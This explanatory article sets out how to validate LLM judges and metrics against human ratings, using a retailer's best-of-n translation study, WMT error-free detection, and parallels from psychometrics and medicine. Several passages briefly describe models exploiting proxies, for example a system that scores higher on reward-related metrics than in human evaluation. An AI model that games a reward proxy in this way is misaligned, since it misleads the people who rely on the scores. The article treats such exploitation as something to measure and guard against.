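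Suppose raters decide whether a comment is toxic. Half accept only "yes", 20% accept only "no", and 30% consider both reasonable. If those 30% choose at random when forced to pick one, 65% of raters will answer "yes". The result would be the same if 65% accepted only "yes" and 35% accepted only "no". But a moderator who wants to remove anything that could reasonably count as toxic needs to know that 80% of raters accept "yes". Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices cannot recover this information unless the options or instructions cover every combination, for example by including "maybe" for cases where both answers are reasonable.

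Using forced-choice ratings instead of response sets can change which judge a developer picks. In tests with 11 rating tasks and eight commercial LLMs, judges chosen with forced-choice ratings performed up to 30% worse than those chosen with response sets. On the toxicity task, Mistral Small ranked first with response sets but seventh out of eight with forced-choice ratings.

The method applies to ratings with a fixed list of options, not to continuous scores. In a best-of-n study, raters could mark every draft that might reasonably be the best, and the developer could count any of those as a correct choice. Better instructions can also reduce the uncertainty. The retailer tells its translators that customers read the texts on phones, so a shorter draft is better if it leaves out nothing important.

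### Report the gain and its uncertainty

The retailer averages the two translators' scores for each draft and calculates how far the judge's choices lie above the average of all eight drafts. Two other ways of choosing provide a comparison:

| Method of choosing | Gain over a random draft (points) |
|---|---|
| LLM judge | 5.1 |
| One translator chooses, the other scores the choice | 8.1 |
| Highest average of the two translators' scores | 13.9 |

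The 13.9 is too high to serve as the gain from perfect selection. A draft with the highest score of eight usually owes part of its lead to the translators' errors, so dividing 5.1 by 13.9 gives a recovery of 37%, which is too low. In the example, the two translators' scores correlate at 0.50 among drafts of the same text. The average of k equally good raters whose scores correlate at r has a reliability of

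Reliability = k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

where reliability is the share of the variance in scores that does not come from rating error. For two translators it is 0.67. If scores and errors are normally distributed, perfect selection would gain 13.9 × √0.67, or 11.4 points, and the judge's recovery is 45%. The judge's gain of 5.1 needs no such correction, provided that the translators do not see the judge's scores.

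The report should also include the judge's within-input correlation (0.37 with the averaged scores, or about 0.45 after allowing for the translators' errors) and how often drafts tied for the top score. Here, drafts tied on 90 of the 400 texts, and the retailer chose among the tied drafts at random.

To calculate a confidence interval, a program draws 400 texts with replacement, keeps all eight drafts of each, and recalculates the gain. It repeats this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Resampling single drafts would be wrong, because drafts of one text share its difficulty and the judge compares them with each other. For an average gain, a simple formula gives nearly the same interval:

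Gain ± 1.96 × s / √N

where s is the standard deviation of the gain from text to text and N is the number of texts. With s at 8.7, the interval is ±0.9 points for 400 texts and would be ±1.7 for 100.

| Texts | Number | Gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 400 | 5.1 | 4.2 to 6.0 |
| Ordinary descriptions | 320 | 6.3 | 5.4 to 7.2 |
| Safety warnings | 80 | 0.3 | −1.5 to 2.1 |

The judge passes the 3-point test overall but fails on safety warnings, where it may do no better than chance, so the retailer limits the plan to ordinary descriptions. The retailer had named safety warnings as a subgroup in advance. If it had searched twenty subgroups afterwards, it would probably have found one with a poor result by luck.

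### Increase the pressure in stages

Since the translators scored all eight drafts, the retailer can also calculate the gain from using fewer drafts without collecting new labels. On ordinary descriptions, the gain would be about 2.5 points with two drafts and about 4.6 with four.

When there are more drafts per description, the translators need to score only the ones the judge chooses. The judge scores 128 drafts of each of the 320 descriptions. The translators then score its choices from the first 8, the first 32 and all 128 on one screen. This takes at most 29 hours and costs about $1,700.

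| Drafts | Judge's average score for its choice | Gain in human score | Gain predicted from the result for 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | 0 | – |
| 8 | 84 | 6.3 | – |
| 32 | 90 | 7.4 | 9.2 |
| 128 | 95 | 6.1 | 11.5 |

The judge's scores keep rising, but the human scores level off and then probably fall. The prediction assumes that the judge is equally accurate at all score levels, so the growing shortfall suggests that it is less accurate among its highest scores. Going from 8 drafts to 32 adds 1.1 points, with an interval from −0.1 to 2.3. That gain is too uncertain to justify four times the computing, so the retailer stays with eight.

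A developer who plans to train on a proxy can plot human-rated quality across checkpoints, the copies of the model saved during training. At each checkpoint, people score new outputs from the current model, and the developer recalculates within-input agreement between the proxy and those scores. If the quality curve is flat or falling, training has stopped helping. The recalculated agreement can help explain why, especially if the developer also checks whether the proxy's errors correlate with features the model can learn, such as length.

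Random samples may miss rare faults, so it helps to search for them deliberately. WMT26 (2026) organises this as a contest: some participants write examples meant to defeat automatic scorers, and others run their scorers on those examples. A developer can use the examples to find weaknesses, but not to estimate how common they are.

### Keep the final evaluation independent

The data used to make these choices can no longer give an unbiased estimate of the result. If a developer tries ten judge prompts on the same 400 texts and keeps the best, part of that prompt's lead will be due to luck. The final test therefore needs new inputs and an evaluator that was not used to select outputs or train the model.

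*LLM-Judge-as-a-System* (Dietz, 2026) explains how evaluation becomes circular without that independence. Researchers first validate an LLM judge on systems that look up documents to answer a question but do not use an LLM judge themselves. Developers then build similar judges into new systems, to rank documents or filter training data. People often confirm that this improves the answers. But when the validated judge evaluates the new systems, its scores partly reflect their access to a similar judge, and a worse system may score higher than a better one.

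Dietz compares this to defining the relevant documents as the top 20 results of the search method BM25. BM25 would then get a perfect score without being a perfect search method. The paper is an argument and reports no new experiments. However, Shy-hunyuan-MT showed the predicted pattern, doing much better on metrics related to its training reward than in human evaluation.

Dietz considers ensembles of judges, varied prompts and hidden labels inadequate as permanent safeguards, because developers can build them into their systems. Dietz is mostly right that people's judgements can't become a reusable component in the same way, but a reward model trained on one group's preferences does carry some of that group's judgement into the system. The final evaluation should therefore use new labels, preferably from people who did not label the proxy's training data.

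WMT's translation competition follows a similar rule. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* gave teams automatic results for their papers, but the organisers announced that the human ranking would replace them. Outside evaluation can also test other products of selection. *In the Blind* (2026) describes a set of pseudo-references, which are translations used in place of human references to evaluate metrics. WMT's annotators scored the set in 2026 as if it were a competing system. Its developers then checked that the annotators had scored the intended version. That version matched all 2,292 documents character for character, while the closest of their other versions matched 94.8%.

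For its final test, the retailer takes 200 new descriptions. Two translators who did not work on the earlier stages see the first draft and the judge's choice in random order. Their work takes about 12 hours and costs about $740. The judge's choice is better by 5.8 points on average, with an interval from 4.1 to 7.5, so the retailer adopts the judge for ordinary descriptions. The whole study cost about $9,100.

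### Decide when to stop and when to test again

Each stage needs a stopping rule based on target quality, not on the proxy's own score. The retailer increases the number of drafts only if the interval for the added gain lies above zero. In training, a developer might stop when two checkpoints in a row bring no clear improvement, and return to an earlier one if serious errors become more common.

A validation result applies to the generator, judge, instructions and type of input that were tested. Dietz argues that agreement figures "expire as system populations shift" and calls for new human judgements in every evaluation cycle. The retailer will repeat the final test whenever it changes the translation model, the judge or the judge's prompt, or starts selling a new kind of product. An LLM provider can also update a judge without changing its name, so the retailer will rescore a fixed set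 of drafts every week and repeat the test if the scores change suddenly.

It also has translators compare 50 published texts with their first drafts each month. The resulting interval of about ±3.5 points is narrow enough to detect if the 5.8-point gain disappears, but not if it halves. Combining four months of results would narrow the interval to about ±1.7 points.

### Detecting error-free translations

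The retailer's judge only has to pick the best of several drafts. Publishing a translation without review also requires deciding whether that translation is good enough.

In 2026 WMT introduced a task for this decision, the detection of error-free segments. Automatic scorers label each translation as error-free or not, without seeing a reference. A translation counts as error-free if human annotators gave it at least 85 points and marked no errors. WMT ranks the scorers by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

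MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of error-free translations that the scorer labels error-free, and TN is the number of faulty translations it labels faulty. FP is the number of faulty translations it labels error-free, and FN is the number of error-free translations it labels faulty.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 translations are error-free. A scorer labels 250 as error-free and is right about 200 of them, which gives it an MCC of 0.63. A scorer that labels every translation faulty would be right 70% of the time, but its MCC counts as zero, which is why WMT includes such a scorer as a baseline. For a publisher, the most important number is precision, the share of "error-free" labels that are correct. The first scorer's precision is 80%, so if the publisher released the translations it labeled error-free without review, one in five would contain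 an error. WMT planned to report precision as a secondary measure.

Scorers can do well on this task partly by recognising easy source texts. This helps the publisher because translations of easy texts are more likely to be error-free. But a good result does not show that the scorer can tell which of two translations of the same text is faulty. A baseline that uses only the source text would separate the two abilities, but WMT's list of baselines does not include one.

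The threshold is another difficulty, since WMT warns against applying the 85-point limit to scores from other sources without checking it. In Zouhar and colleagues' smaller test, clearer guidelines and a new interface raised the number of errors that translators marked from 2.8 to 3.5 per segment, even with one translation on screen. "Error-free" can therefore be a stricter label under some instructions than others. According to *In the Blind*, only 19.2% of the translated segments in the 2026 human evaluation had more than one round of annotation, so for most segments a single annotator's missed error could decide the label.

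Garland and Berger had no labels made by the new method when they entered this task. They screened prompts with ROC analysis, which plots the share of errors a scorer catches against the share of correct items it wrongly flags, at every threshold. Two scorers with similar curves could still react very differently to a small change in threshold, so they gave up some accuracy on older data and chose a prompt whose Matthews correlation coefficient stayed nearly constant over a wide range of thresholds. They admit that extrapolating to new languages and a new labelling method was a leap of faith, and advise production users to adapt the system with their own data.

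A developer must also decide which errors matter. Garland and Berger's earlier paper, *ROC Analysis for Evaluating Translation Quality Estimation Systems* (2026), repeats its analysis with two definitions, one that counts every error and one that tolerates several minor errors but no major ones. A shop might accept the looser definition for product descriptions but not for safety warnings.

### How much evidence is enough

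Educational and psychological testing has long required higher reliability for decisions about individuals than for comparisons of groups. In *Psychometric Theory* (1994), Jum Nunnally and Ira Bernstein suggest that a reliability of 0.80 is often adequate for comparing groups in research. For important decisions about individuals, they consider 0.90 the bare minimum and 0.95 desirable. The standard deviation of the error is 45% of the standard deviation of the scores at a reliability of 0.80, and 22% at 0.95.

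The retailer's labels show why the standards differ. The average of two translators' scores has a reliability of only 0.67, yet 400 texts were enough to measure the average gain to within a point. The retailer would need nine translators to score a single draft with a reliability of 0.90.

These thresholds should not be required for best-of-n selection. If the retailer's judge makes a poor choice, the customer gets a draft that the model might have produced anyway, so even a weak judge can be worth using. The stricter standard fits decisions such as publishing without review or rejecting a job application better, because they have no such harmless fallback. High reliability is also not enough by itself, because a judge can give the same biased verdict every time.

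Medicine has a closer parallel to training on a proxy, the surrogate endpoint. This is a measurement, such as tumour growth, that researchers use in place of an outcome that takes longer to observe, such as survival. In 2000, Marc Buyse, Geert Molenberghs and their colleagues proposed two tests for surrogates. The individual-level test is whether patients with better surrogate measurements also have better outcomes, after allowing for their treatment. The trial-level test is whether, across many trials, treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more.

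A surrogate can predict individual patients' outcomes and still mislead doctors about a treatment. After a heart attack, patients with frequent irregular heartbeats are more likely to die. Drugs that suppressed those heartbeats therefore seemed promising, but in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial of the late 1980s, patients who took either of two such drugs died more often than those on a placebo.

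Within-input agreement resembles the individual-level test and is the more relevant of the two for selecting among existing drafts. Training is an intervention, like a drug, so a metric used as a reward needs something like the trial-level test to show whether changes that raise its score also raise quality. Ordinary system-level agreement can't replace that test, because the systems compared usually differ for reasons unrelated to optimising the metric.

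Few developers can afford enough training runs for a trial-level test. A correlation of 0.8 between gains in reward and gains in quality across five runs would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.28 to 0.99. Until someone has much more data, a developer should measure the quality of each trained model directly instead of inferring it from the reward.

### Reducing the cost of labels

Few teams are likely to spend $9,100 to validate a judge they adopted to avoid paying people, but a simpler study is often enough. If translators had scored only the first draft and the judge's choice for each of the 400 texts, the main stage would have cost about $1,500 instead of $6,600, and the interval would have widened only from ±0.9 to ±1.2 points. However, the retailer could not have calculated recovery or tested the judge with fewer drafts per text. It would also have needed new labels to test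 another judge, because that judge would choose different drafts. The full design therefore makes sense for comparing several judges, and the simpler one for checking a judge the developer has already chosen.

*Prediction-powered inference*, which Gao and colleagues adapted for comparing translation systems, can also reduce the number of human labels needed. It estimates the average human score by combining human scores for a small random sample of inputs with the judge's scores for many more. The estimate stays unbiased for any fixed weight on the judge's scores, even if the judge is badly biased or the systems have trained on it, though the judge may then save fewer labels.

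The savings have a limit. With L labelled and U unlabelled inputs, and the best weight on the judge's scores, the method reduces the variance of the estimate by

r² × U / (L + U)

where r is the correlation between the judge's score differences and the human score differences. Suppose r is 0.45 in the retailer's final test. Even with unlimited unlabelled texts, the method would save about 20% of the labels, or 40 of the 200 texts. That is about two and a half hours of work. To save half of the labels, r would have to be 0.71, and to save 90% it would have to be 0.95.

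In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (2025), Florian Dorner, Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt prove a stricter limit for judging whether answers are correct. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction of this kind can save more than half of the labels. The savings in their experiments were even smaller. This limit matters most for the newest models, because there may be no clearly better judge.

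Small samples need extra care because researchers must estimate the best weight from the labelled inputs, and the usual intervals assume that the estimate is roughly normally distributed. Gao and colleagues offer a permutation test that avoids the normal approximation but requires the score differences to be symmetrically distributed.

Prediction-powered inference corrects an average but doesn't change individual scores, so the order of the drafts stays the same. A developer can use it to measure with fewer human labels whether selection works, but it doesn't improve the judge's selections.

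### Evidence for each use

| Use | Outputs to label | Results to report | Test before relying on the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing systems | One output per input from each system, including systems tuned on the proxy | System-level agreement, with close pairs shown separately | Human comparison of the leading systems |
| Filtering data | A random sample of the collection, with extra examples near the threshold | Precision and recall on easy and hard inputs, and a source-only baseline | Comparison of models trained on filtered and on randomly chosen data |
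| Publishing without review | Outputs from the system in use | Precision, severity of missed errors, and the effect of moving the threshold | Human review of everything at first, then regular samples |
| Best-of-n selection and reranking | All n outputs per input, or only the proxy's choice and the current default | Gain over current practice with an interval, results by subgroup and, if all outputs have labels, within-input agreement, ties and recovery | Gain at larger n, then a human comparison on new inputs |
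| Labelling preference pairs | Pairs from the model that will train on them | Accuracy on pairs with a real difference, and features that predict the errors | Human comparison of the trained model with the original |
| Reinforcement learning | Groups of outputs from the original model and from several checkpoints | Within-input agreement at each checkpoint, and errors the model could learn to exploit | Quality plotted against reward during training, then a human comparison on new inputs |
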